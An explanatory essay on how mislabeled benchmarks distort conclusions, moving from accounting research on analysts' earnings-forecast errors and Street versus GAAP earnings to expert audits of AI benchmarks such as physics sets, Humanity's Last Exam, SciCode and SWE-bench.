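In *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003) examined 33,548 quarterly forecast errors from 1985 to 1998, using consensus forecasts from Zacks. They expressed each error as a percentage of the share price, so an error of −0.5 on a $40 share means earnings were 20 cents below the forecast.

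The average error was −0.126, which makes analysts look optimistic. The median was zero, which makes them look unbiased. But 48% of the errors were positive, 40% were negative and 12% were exactly zero, which makes them look pessimistic. Researchers had been reaching all three conclusions for decades, and this dataset supports each one.

The errors were lopsided in two ways. Large errors were more often negative than positive, with 13% of all errors below −0.5 and 7% above +0.5. Abarbanell and Lehavy call this the *tail asymmetry*. Among errors of 0.1 or less in either direction, positive ones outnumbered negative ones by 1.63 to 1, which they call the *middle asymmetry*. The large negative errors pull the average down, while the many small positive errors raise the count of positive errors.

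Both groups are small. The smallest errors include roughly 1,100 more positive ones than an even split would give, about 3% of the sample. Dropping the most negative 3% of errors brings the average of the rest close to zero. The answer to whether analysts are generally optimistic therefore depended on about 3% of the quarters in the sample.

Deleting items with doubtful labels can give a very different answer from correcting the labels. In *Are financial analysts' forecasts of corporate profits rational?*, Keane and Runkle (1998) excluded quarters with large one-off charges, on the reasonable grounds that analysts don't try to forecast such charges, and found little sign of irrationality in the remaining forecasts. But in a 2002 working paper, *Differences in Commercial Database Reported Earnings*, Abarbanell and Lehavy found that companies with large one-off charges also tend to have extremely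 negative forecast errors when the charges are left out of earnings. Excluding those quarters therefore removed bad misses that would have stayed in the sample if Keane and Runkle had corrected the earnings figures instead.

The same few observations affect tests of how well analysts respond to news. After bad news, such as a fall in earnings, errors were negative on average, which suggests that analysts hadn't cut their forecasts enough. After good news, the conclusion depends on the statistic. Among companies whose earnings had just risen the most, the average error was negative, as though analysts had raised their forecasts too much. But positive errors outnumbered negative ones by 1.45 to 1, as though analysts hadn't raised them enough.

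Abarbanell and Lehavy note that general theories of analysts' psychology or incentives didn't predict forecasts that are usually a little too low and occasionally far too high. The way managers prepare earnings might produce both patterns.

### Removing managers' choices from earnings

Earnings differ from cash flow because of *accruals*. If a company sells goods on credit in March and the customer pays in May, the sale counts towards March earnings. If the company decides that its unsold stock has lost value, earnings fall even though no cash has moved. Many accruals are estimates, so managers have some latitude over the earnings they report.

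A manager who is about to miss the forecast by a cent can raise earnings by assuming that slightly more customers will pay. A manager who is certain to miss by a lot may write off everything possible at once, which accountants call an "earnings bath", to make later quarters look better. Accounting rules also let companies record losses immediately but restrict when they can record gains, so managers can make large reductions in earnings more easily than large increases. Even an unbiased forecast would often look slightly too low, and sometimes far too high, when measured against earnings prepared this way.

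To test this idea, Abarbanell and Lehavy estimated each company's *unexpected accruals*, the part of its accruals that a statistical model can't predict from its sales and equipment. They used a standard method called the modified Jones model. It begins with total accruals as a share of the company's assets:

total accruals = (ΔCA − ΔCL − ΔCash + ΔSTD − DEP) / A

Here Δ means the change since the previous quarter, CA is current assets such as stock and unpaid customer bills, CL is current liabilities, STD is the debt included in those liabilities, DEP is depreciation and amortization, and A is the previous quarter's total assets. Taking out cash and debt leaves mainly the changes that come from running the business. The model then predicts what accruals should have been:

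expected accruals = a₁(1/A) + a₂(ΔREV − ΔREC) + a₃PPE

REV is revenue, REC is money owed to the company, and PPE is property, plant and equipment, all scaled by assets. The three coefficients are estimated from at least ten quarters of the company's own data. These variables are included because growing sales normally bring more inventory and unpaid bills, and more equipment brings more depreciation. Subtracting expected accruals from total accruals leaves the unexpected part, which may reflect managers' choices or only a poor prediction.

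Abarbanell and Lehavy subtracted unexpected accruals from reported earnings and recalculated every forecast error. The table shows the ratio of positive to negative errors.

| Size of error (% of share price) | Earnings as reported | Unexpected accruals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
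| 0.5 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Over 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Both asymmetries almost disappear. The quarters with the most negative unexpected accruals also had extremely negative forecast errors on average. Abarbanell and Lehavy conclude that some apparent forecast errors may come from using the wrong benchmark, though they say analysts' judgement and incentives could still contribute.

Noise could also have produced the change from 1.63 to 0.95, which makes it weaker evidence against the earnings figures than it looks. Half of the original forecast errors lay between −0.149 and 0.137. Half of the unexpected accruals, measured in the same units, lay between −1.349 and 1.350, a range about nine times as wide. After the subtraction, an adjusted error is therefore mostly an unexpected accrual with its sign reversed. Unexpected accruals were positive 50.8% of the time and negative 49.2%, so subtracting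 them would pull every ratio in the table towards 1 even if no manager had manipulated anything. Subtracting the unexpected accruals of another company, picked at random, would test this. If the ratios moved just as far towards 1, the table would be little evidence that managers had manipulated earnings.

The link between very negative accruals and very negative errors is harder to attribute to noise. But companies with the largest positive unexpected accruals also fell well short of their forecasts on average, and earnings baths can't explain that.

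### Cohen and Lys's reply

Cohen and Lys (2003), in *A Note on Analysts’ Earnings Forecast Errors Distribution*, assembled a similar sample of 29,285 forecast errors. They agreed that the errors were lopsided but disputed much of what Abarbanell and Lehavy inferred from this.

One dispute was about the persistence of forecast errors. Analysts who were too optimistic about a company last quarter tend to be too optimistic again this quarter, which suggests that they don't learn fully from their mistakes. Abarbanell and Lehavy found a correlation of 0.15 between consecutive errors. When they sorted the pairs into ten groups by the size of the current error, the correlation was 0.17 in the group with the most negative errors and close to zero in the others. They concluded that the extreme tail disproportionately influenced the overall result.

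Cohen and Lys showed that this kind of sorting is misleading. They generated 35,000 pairs of artificial numbers with a correlation of about 0.15 and no lopsided tail, and sorted them the same way. The correlation fell to about 0.06 in the two extreme groups and to between 0.01 and 0.02 in the eight middle ones. The extremes seemed to produce the correlation, even though every pair came from the same process. Sorting by the outcome leaves so little variation within each middle group that the relationship nearly vanishes there. Audits that choose AI answers by how they were marked have the same problem.

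Sorting can't explain everything that Abarbanell and Lehavy found. In the simulation, both extreme groups had the same modest correlation, while in the real data it was 0.17 at the negative end and zero at the positive end. But when Cohen and Lys removed the 1,322 most influential quarters from their own sample, the correlation between the ranks of consecutive errors rose only from 0.235 to 0.248, so the persistence seems to be widespread. It may still not be entirely the analysts' fault, because a company that takes large charges in two consecutive quarters will produce two large misses, and Abarbanell and Lehavy found runs of very negative accruals among the worst errors.

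Cohen and Lys also compared the lower tails of forecast errors and earnings. They argued that if managers' accounting choices caused the extreme negative forecast errors, earnings should have at least as heavy a tail. But 2.107% of forecast errors were more than three standard deviations below the mean, compared with only 0.992% of earnings. They took this as a sign that something besides accounting contributed to the extreme errors.

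The large difference between the two standard deviations weakens this argument. The standard deviation of forecast errors was 0.74% of the share price, so their tail began about 2.2 percentage points below the mean. For earnings it was 2.88%, so the tail began about 8.6 points below. An unforecast write-off worth 3% of the share price would put an otherwise accurate forecast in the tail of the errors, but would leave most companies' earnings well outside the earnings tail. Accounting choices could therefore produce the pattern that Cohen and Lys found.

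Their doubts about the accrual model are more damaging. When they added the unexpected accruals back to earnings, about 35% of the extreme negative errors became positive. If managers chose those accruals, many of them turned a quarter that would have beaten the forecast into one that missed it badly. Some may have done so to make later quarters look better. But the accruals may also have been unavoidable, such as restructuring costs after a merger. In that case, the model misclassified ordinary accounting as manipulation, and a good analyst might have foreseen the costs.

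### What analysts are trying to get right

Whether a forecast is biased also depends on the forecaster's *loss function*, the measure of error the forecaster is trying to minimise. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of earning $1.00 a share and a 10% chance of a write-off that reduces its earnings to zero. Its average earnings are $0.90 a share and its median earnings are $1.00.

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
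|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| $1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An analyst who wants the smallest absolute error should forecast $1.00, while one who wants the smallest squared error, which penalises big misses more heavily, should forecast $0.90. The $1.00 forecast will be too high by ten cents on average. A researcher who tests whether the average error is zero will call this optimism, even though $1.00 is the best possible forecast by the absolute-error standard.

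Gu and Wu (2003), in *Earnings skewness and analyst forecast bias*, suggested that analysts forecast the median. Basu and Markov (2003) reran the usual tests on the assumption that analysts minimise absolute errors and found little evidence that analysts misuse information. Abarbanell and Lehavy replied that researchers know too little about how analysts are paid to say which loss function is right, and that choosing one that makes the errors look rational is much like trimming the tail of the error distribution. Cohen and Lys were surprised that Abarbanell and Lehavy would dismiss this line of work, since nobody can define bias without saying what the forecaster was aiming at.

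Cohen and Lys are right about the definition, and forecasts aimed at the median can explain an average error below zero alongside a median error of zero. But such forecasts should be too low about as often as too high, so they don't easily explain why positive errors outnumbered negative ones by 48 to 40. Analysts may also anticipate what managers will do. Cohen and Lys cite Liu (2003), who found that analysts forecast below the median for companies that seemed likely to push their earnings down.

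### Do investors prefer Street earnings?

Researchers measure how strongly share prices react to earnings with an *earnings response coefficient*, the slope of a line relating a share's unexpected return to the earnings surprise. Bradshaw and Sloan (2002), in *GAAP versus The Street*, found that the coefficient for Street earnings exceeded the one for GAAP earnings by a growing margin during the 1990s. Investors seemed to be relying more and more on Street earnings. Researchers also disagreed about whether this was because Street earnings were more informative or because companies had persuaded investors to ignore bad news.

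Cohen, Hann and Ogneva (2006), in *Another Look at GAAP versus The Street*, proposed that much of the change was in the data. The coefficient is

cov(surprise, return) / var(surprise)

If the measured surprise contains noise that is unrelated to the true surprise and to the return, the variance in the denominator grows but the covariance doesn't, so the coefficient shrinks. Noise with the same variance as the true surprise would halve the coefficient, making investors look half as responsive as they were.

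The noise came from comparing earnings on one definition with expectations on another. Until the early 1990s, I/B/E/S often recorded a company's actual earnings without removing the items that analysts had left out of their forecasts. In the factory example, it might have compared earnings of $0.80 with the $1.00 forecast and recorded a Street surprise of −$0.20, when the true surprise was +$0.02. I/B/E/S then changed its procedures so that the two definitions matched better.

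GAAP surprises had a different fault that the change didn't fix. Few GAAP forecasts were available, so researchers measured GAAP surprises against Street forecasts. Suppose the company had announced the factory closure in advance, and investors expected the $0.22 charge and therefore GAAP earnings of $0.78. Actual earnings of $0.80 would have been a positive surprise of $0.02, but the usual method would still record −$0.20 because it compares them with the $1.00 Street forecast.

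Cohen and colleagues studied 188,732 company quarters from 1985 to 2003. The variance of Street surprises fell sharply around when I/B/E/S changed its procedures, while the variance of GAAP surprises stayed roughly level. The covariance of Street surprises with returns did not rise relative to that of GAAP surprises. The gap between the coefficients therefore grew as the Street data became less noisy, with no sign that investors had become more interested in them.

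They also reversed the regression, predicting the surprise from the return, so that random noise in the surprise would scatter the points more but not flatten the line. In the reversed version, the gap between Street and GAAP no longer grew over time. When they pooled the years, a gap in favour of Street earnings remained after 1992, but it was statistically significant in only five of the eleven individual years, compared with all eleven in the ordinary regressions.

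In a later paper, *Letting the "Tail Wag the Dog"* (2007), Abarbanell and Lehavy found that a small number of extreme observations produced the growing gap. This is consistent with a mismatch in definitions, since a large charge that appears in actual earnings but not in the forecast creates an extreme observation.

Later researchers had a better benchmark, because data providers had begun to collect analysts' forecasts of GAAP earnings. Bradshaw, Christensen and colleagues used these forecasts in *Analysts' GAAP earnings forecasts and their implications for accounting research* (2018) to show that conventional GAAP forecast errors contained 37% measurement error. They also re-examined companies that seemed to have met forecasts only by leaving out expenses, and found that researchers had misidentified 34% of them. The company in the factory example would be misidentified in this way, because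 it beat the $0.78 that investors expected under GAAP and so didn't need to leave anything out. Even after the correction, investors reacted more to non-GAAP earnings, and Bradshaw and colleagues declared the long debate settled.

But the GAAP forecasts were also flawed. Chen and Koester (2025), in *GAAP Earnings Forecast Quality*, studied a change in tax law that had a large and predictable effect on GAAP earnings. Investors responded promptly, but analysts' GAAP forecasts generally ignored it. Between 2004 and 2019, many GAAP forecasts were also identical to the Street forecasts for the same company, even though the two earnings figures turned out to differ. Such forecasts make investors seem less responsive to GAAP earnings than they are, so the 2018 correction still somewhat favoured non-GAAP earnings.

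Theodore Christensen, a co-author of the 2018 paper, and his colleagues now call the claim that investors react more to non-GAAP earnings "essentially a misnomer" (Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues, 2025, *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance*). American companies that announce non-GAAP earnings must publish GAAP earnings alongside them, so nobody can observe how investors would respond to the non-GAAP figure alone. The non-GAAP figure also depends on the GAAP one, because it always equals GAAP earnings plus the net expenses that managers exclude.

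A typical regression predicts the return from both surprises:

return = α + b_N × (non-GAAP surprise) + b_G × (GAAP surprise)

Suppose the company receives an unexpected gain of one cent a share. If managers include it in non-GAAP earnings, the GAAP and non-GAAP surprises both rise by a cent, and the predicted effect is b_N + b_G. If they exclude it, only the GAAP surprise rises, and the predicted effect is b_G. b_N is the predicted effect when GAAP earnings stay the same and managers exclude another cent of expenses. Comparing b_N with b_G therefore compares excluding more expenses with receiving a gain that managers leave out. Neither coefficient measures how much investors care about one earnings figure overall, so b_N > b_G does not show that they prefer non-GAAP earnings, as researchers had concluded.

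Using data from 2003 to 2020, Christensen and colleagues found that investors reacted much more strongly to income that managers included in non-GAAP earnings than to income they excluded. This suggests that investors use GAAP and non-GAAP earnings together, relying on managers' choices to judge which parts of GAAP earnings matter.

### Who decides what counts as Street earnings

Researchers had generally assumed that data providers passed on the analysts' view of what belonged in Street earnings. *The Roles of Data Providers and Analysts in the Production* (Bochkay, Markov and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption using a rule change at Thomson Reuters, which then ran I/B/E/S. Before September 2009, if a company announced an unexpected charge or gain, Thomson Reuters waited to see whether most analysts excluded it. Afterwards, it excluded all such items immediately.

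Bochkay and colleagues compared announcements that contained unexpected items with those that didn't, before and after the change. Street figures for the affected announcements came out about six hours sooner, relative to the others, and became better at predicting future cash flows. Analysts' own figures for what the company had earned also moved closer to the Thomson Reuters figure, and their forecasts for the next quarter became about 9% more accurate and 6% less spread out.

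Some of that extra accuracy may be real, since analysts no longer had to spend time deciding how to treat each charge. But accuracy is measured against Street earnings, so an analyst who adopts the provider's definition will score better without knowing anything more about the company.

Companies also influence the definition of earnings. *Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance* (Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu, 2025) studied American companies in the S&P 1,500 index from 2005 to 2021. In about 25% of company-quarters, managers gave advance figures for items that analysts often exclude, such as restructuring costs, without explicitly forecasting non-GAAP earnings. In 2009, for example, Harley-Davidson told investors to expect $160 million to $190 million in restructuring costs and described them as one-time charges. Analysts were 9.4% more likely to revise what they excluded after such guidance.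 Managers can therefore affect both the earnings a company reports and which costs count when investors compare those earnings with the forecast.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

If a model is asked how much the company in the factory example earned per share, both $1.02 and $0.80 are defensible answers. An answer key that accepts only one contains a reference error because the question is ambiguous, and the remedy is to specify in the question which earnings figure is meant. When the answer is a prediction, the evaluator should also state the scoring rule, because the model needs it to choose the better forecast. For the company with a 10% chance of a write-off, a forecast of $1.00 does well on absolute error and slightly less well on squared error.

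The I/B/E/S episode suggests caution in comparing scores over time. If a benchmark's maker corrects the answer key between two model releases, the newer model may score higher partly because of the correction. Grading both models' saved answers against both versions of the key would separate the effect of the correction from any difference between the models. Scores can also depend on who wrote the key and who could see it. Analysts agreed more with Thomson Reuters once its rule was clear, and a model trained on a public answer key may likewise score higher by reproducing the key's mistakes.

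Corrections need testing as much as the labels they replace. The accrual adjustment was so noisy that it might have hidden any pattern, and the GAAP forecasts meant to fix one measurement error introduced another. An evaluator who adjusts scores for suspected label errors can apply the same adjustment to labels known to be correct, or shuffle the adjustments among the questions. If the apparent bias also disappears in these tests, its disappearance after the real adjustment is not evidence that label errors caused it.

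Other parts of the accounting problem carry over less well. GAAP and Street earnings are both conventions, and no further fact about the company shows which one is its "true" earnings, whereas many benchmark questions have a right answer regardless of the key, and an expert can often work it out. Managers also know the forecast before they finish their accounts and may adjust earnings to beat it. An answer key written in advance can't depend on a particular model's answer, though the judgment of a human or AI grader who sees the answer first can. Finally, an evaluator can ask a model the same question again with one detail changed, while accounting researchers have only one version of each quarter and whatever rule changes a data provider happens to make.

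## Expert re-grading of answers marked wrong

The most direct way to find out why a model lost points is to show experts the answers the grader rejected, along with the questions and the answer key. Since 2025, several teams have done this for well-known benchmarks and traced many of the failures, sometimes nearly all, to the benchmark or the grader.

### The physics audit

Ansari and colleagues, mainly from Yale University, wanted to know why leading models scored badly on physics benchmarks when physicists who used the models at work reported that they were very capable. They chose six benchmarks. Three of them, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, consist of exercises and exam-style problems. Specialists wrote the questions in the other three: CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, CritPt covers research-level problems from most areas of physics, and HLE-Physics is the physics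 part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge.

On four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the experts reviewed the question only if the grader rejected all five. On PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had one attempt. The graders accepted 252 of its 502 answers, and the experts reviewed the other 250. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the experts reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers. They covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because they lacked specialists for the rest.

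Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 rejections. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. That review may have influenced them. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and disagreed about 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of these disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. In the remaining 22, or 11% of the questions with two reviews, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question and had to outline an approach before reading any reference solution.

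Reviewers removed flawed questions from the first four benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired them if they could. For example, one CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins. It sets the strength of the interaction to 1 but doesn't specify whether this number multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions, and because each interaction involves two spins, the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the full energy formula.

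| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Reference errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Failed questions only** | **250** | **143** | **95** | **12** |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
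| **All six** | **356** | **194** | **95** | **19** |

The reviewers attributed 12 of the 250 failures (4.8%) to the model. The total for all six benchmarks, 19 model errors among 308 cases, is harder to interpret because the 51 reference errors in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are flawed questions, and the model may have received credit on some of them.

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed programs to compare answers, produced 88 of the 95 grader errors. In one case, the PRISM-Physics program rejected a four-part answer about a diver even though it differed from the reference only in notation, such as writing (bV₀/m)t instead of bV₀t/m.

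The 4.8% figure is not the share of model errors among all of GPT-5.6-Sol's wrong answers, because on HLE-Physics and PHYBench the reviewers saw only questions that the model had failed in all five attempts. They recorded eight model errors on HLE-Physics, but when GPT-5.6-Sol later made four attempts at each of the 116 questions that remained after the audit, the grader rejected about 99 of its 464 answers. Model errors were much more common among single attempts than among the questions it failed every time, where bad labels are concentrated.

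### How much the scores rose

Ansari and colleagues reran the models on the retained questions and used a language model to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts (five for the first CritPt score). The last column shows each score multiplied by the number of questions, which is the average number of answers marked correct per attempt.

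| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Credit, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

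On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model earned far more credit because the new grader accepted right answers that the old programs had rejected. On HLE-Physics it earned slightly less credit, but its score still rose by 31 points because the reviewers removed 86 questions that it had nearly always failed. They had good reason to remove them, but the scores before and after cover different sets of questions. With all 86 questions repaired, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on the full 202 would range from about 45% if it solved none of them to about 88% if it solved them all.

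Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cover different questions, but they argue that the removed questions aren't simply ones the model can't do, because it often reached a correct solution when the reference was wrong. The results on CMT-Benchmark support this argument. The reviewers repaired 29 of the benchmark's 30 flawed questions and removed only one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader marking the answers before and after.

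The CritPt result is the most surprising. CritPt's official solutions are secret, so the specialists solved the problems themselves. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they reviewed, compared with its published score of 32.3% on all 70. After the repairs, it scored 87.5%, so about 50 points of the 55-point increase over the published score came before any repair. The 14 unreviewed questions can't explain much of that increase, because even if the model had failed all of them in the published evaluation, it would have scored only about 40% on the other 56.

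The rest of the gap must come from the official solutions, the official grader or the way each team ran the model, including which tools it could use. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading, because they had seen grading programs on two other benchmarks reject many equivalent answers. Confirming this would require the official solutions and question-by-question results. The new solutions could also contain some of the model's own mistakes, because the specialists could use AI tools, though they had to verify the results independently. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, which makes such mistakes less likely to be the main explanation.

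### The model errors that remained

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 retained questions. Nineteen of those 45 were in HLE-Physics.

Sometimes the model solved a slightly different problem, as in the vacuum-diagram question. In a question about sodium light passing through two slits, it used the one wavelength that the question excluded. It also overlooked cases that a question allowed. For example, it accepted the claim that a material was superconducting, although the question allowed the electrons to be unable to move between sites, which makes superconductivity impossible.

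Other errors came from using a sound rule where it didn't apply. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path, provided their positions are all taken at the same instant. GPT-5.6-Sol applied this rule to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could land at different times. In another question, the model copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

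Many of these mistakes appeared in all four attempts, so a strong model can disagree with the answer key every time and still be wrong. Consistent disagreement is a reason to check a label, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong.

### What reviewing only the failures misses

A *one-sided audit* reviews only the answers marked wrong, so it can find undeserved blame but not undeserved credit. A two-sided audit also reviews answers marked correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the grader's marks compare with the truth as follows:

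| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly correct** | 740 | 60 |
| **Truly incorrect** | 60 | 140 |

The model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and scores 80%, because the grader wrongly rejects as many answers as it wrongly accepts. Experts who review only the 200 rejected answers will find 60 that deserved credit and raise the score to 86%. If they also review the accepted answers, they will find 60 that didn't deserve credit, and the score will return to 80%. Reviewing only the rejected answers therefore makes an accurate score six points too high. The experts already judge every answer correctly, so reviewing the rejected answers more carefully wouldn't fix this.

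Removing the questions instead of correcting them still leaves the score too high. If bad labels caused the grader's mistakes and the experts delete the 60 questions on which it rejected right answers, the model scores 800 out of 940, or 85%, but it is right on only 740 of those questions, or 79%.

A two-sided audit can require fairly little work because the experts need to check only a random sample of the accepted answers. In this example, they would expect to find about 15 wrong answers in a sample of 200, which implies about 60 among all 800. If they found none in 200, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the accepted answers were wrong, and so that undeserved credit added less than 1.2 points to the score.

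Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers on the four physics benchmarks with one-sided audits. CMT-Benchmark gives some idea of what a review of them might find, because its reviewers checked all 50 questions and found flaws in 30. In the original evaluation, GPT-5.6-Sol received credit at least once in four attempts on 36 questions and never on the other 14. It therefore received credit on at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions, and reviewers who checked only the questions it always failed would have missed these. Some of that credit may have been deserved, since a model can guess the intended convention in an ambiguous question. On balance, the flaws still lowered the model's score.

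A one-sided audit can also affect comparisons between models. Ansari and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol's failures to decide which questions to review. They removed flawed questions that it failed, but flawed questions on which it matched the key stayed in the test and could still penalise other models. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. On CMT-Benchmark, where the reviewers checked everything, its lead shrank from 7.5 to 2.0 points. Chance could explain differences this small, but the selection would favour GPT-5.6-Sol, as the change on HLE-Physics did.

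### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Other parts of the exam have problems similar to those in HLE-Physics. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 questions contributed by academic specialists, keeping only those that leading models of the time had failed. Later that year, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used expert review and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions, and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who screened the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answer fully.

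The exam's makers then ran their own check on a health-focused set of questions. They estimated the error rate at 18%, or 25% when they counted expert disagreement more as FutureHouse had. On difficult questions, a single dissenting specialist or contradictory paper doesn't always prove the answer key wrong, so the measured error rate depends on how much disagreement the auditors require before they count an answer as an error.

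*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, is the most complete check so far. It covered all 2,500 questions, whether or not any model had failed them. Outside specialists first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, yielding 1,143 revised questions. The team couldn't resolve the other 689.

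One of the corrected answers concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often proposals are accepted when the same model plays both roles. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the two roles. In theory the two sets of probabilities are identical and every proposal is accepted, so the corrected answer is exactly 100%.

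Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which the grader doesn't use, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues therefore reported results separately for text-only questions where they had changed the question or the answer. On these, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.0 points. Its accuracy on the whole text-only exam rose by 10.0 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If the gain on the whole text-only exam came only from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of it (10.0/38.0). The same calculation for the other six models in the results gives 24% to 29%.

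These scores also account for undeserved credit. Under the original key, GPT-5.2 received credit on 14.4% of the questions that the experts later changed. It lost that credit under the new key if its answer matched one the experts had found wrong. The net gain was still large, so on this exam bad labels caused many more right answers to be marked wrong than wrong answers to be marked right.

The main weakness is that the models' answers served as evidence. Repeated disagreement between the models and the key helped identify doubtful questions, and models proposed some of the repairs. Experts made every final decision, but if they relied on the models when they were unsure, the new key would tend to count mistakes that models share as correct. Specialists who hadn't seen any model's answer could check a random sample to estimate how often this happened.

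### Audits of programming benchmarks

The most common fault in programming benchmarks is a test that rejects correct code. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 problems in the test set of SciCode, a benchmark in which models write code for research problems. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves it only by passing every step. The researchers found 263 defects. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the other 262 defects. Of these, 192 could cause the tests to reject correct code, 8 made the tests too lenient, and 62 had neither effect.

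In the largest group of defects, the tests enforced conventions that were missing from the instructions, such as the sign of the last column of a matrix when either sign is valid. Another problem required the code to match the reference to a relative precision of 10⁻¹⁵, finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Some tests required one particular random sequence, and the researchers replaced these with tests of the final statistic. Most of the defects that made correct code fail took specialist knowledge to recognise, which helps explain why they remained in a widely used benchmark for two years.

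SciCode gives a cleaner comparison than HLE-Physics because Hu, Deng and colleagues tested models on the same 64 problems before and after the repairs. The twelve models passed 45–60% of the steps before and 84–98% after. The share of whole problems they solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%, because a single faulty test had been enough to fail a whole problem. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first in whole problems solved on the original benchmark but sixth on the corrected one, although most of these scores come from a single run.

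The people who wrote the corrections also reviewed them, so the audit has had no external check. Adding a missing convention also gives the model extra information. The researchers argue that this makes the question fair without making the science easier, and their examples support this, since the sign of a column has little to do with scientific skill. They found only eight lenient tests, which may be an undercount. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode's tests to study automated code reviewers. It sampled one reviewer's warnings about code that had passed, and some of those warnings pointed to tests too weak to tell different outputs apart.

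OpenAI has audited SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs reported in open-source projects and grades the fixes with tests the models can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers vet the tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests check fixes for three.

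This audit was one-sided, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the count was 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

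This time the reviewers also looked for undeserved credit. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and the agents judged the same of 4.1%. Undeserved credit was therefore a much larger problem here than one would expect from the eight lenient tests in SciCode.

### The ceiling check

An evaluator can compare an estimated rate of label errors with models' actual scores. If a share w of the labels is wrong, a model that is always right will score 1 − w, because it matches only the correct labels. A model with a higher score, S, must have matched wrong labels on at least S − (1 − w) of the questions. For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong and a model scores 85%, it matched wrong labels on at least 5% of the questions. If it didn't, the estimate of w is too high or the grader is accepting answers that don't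 match the key.

A model that scores below the ceiling may still be matching many wrong labels, because it can lose as many points on correctly labeled questions as it gains from the wrong labels.

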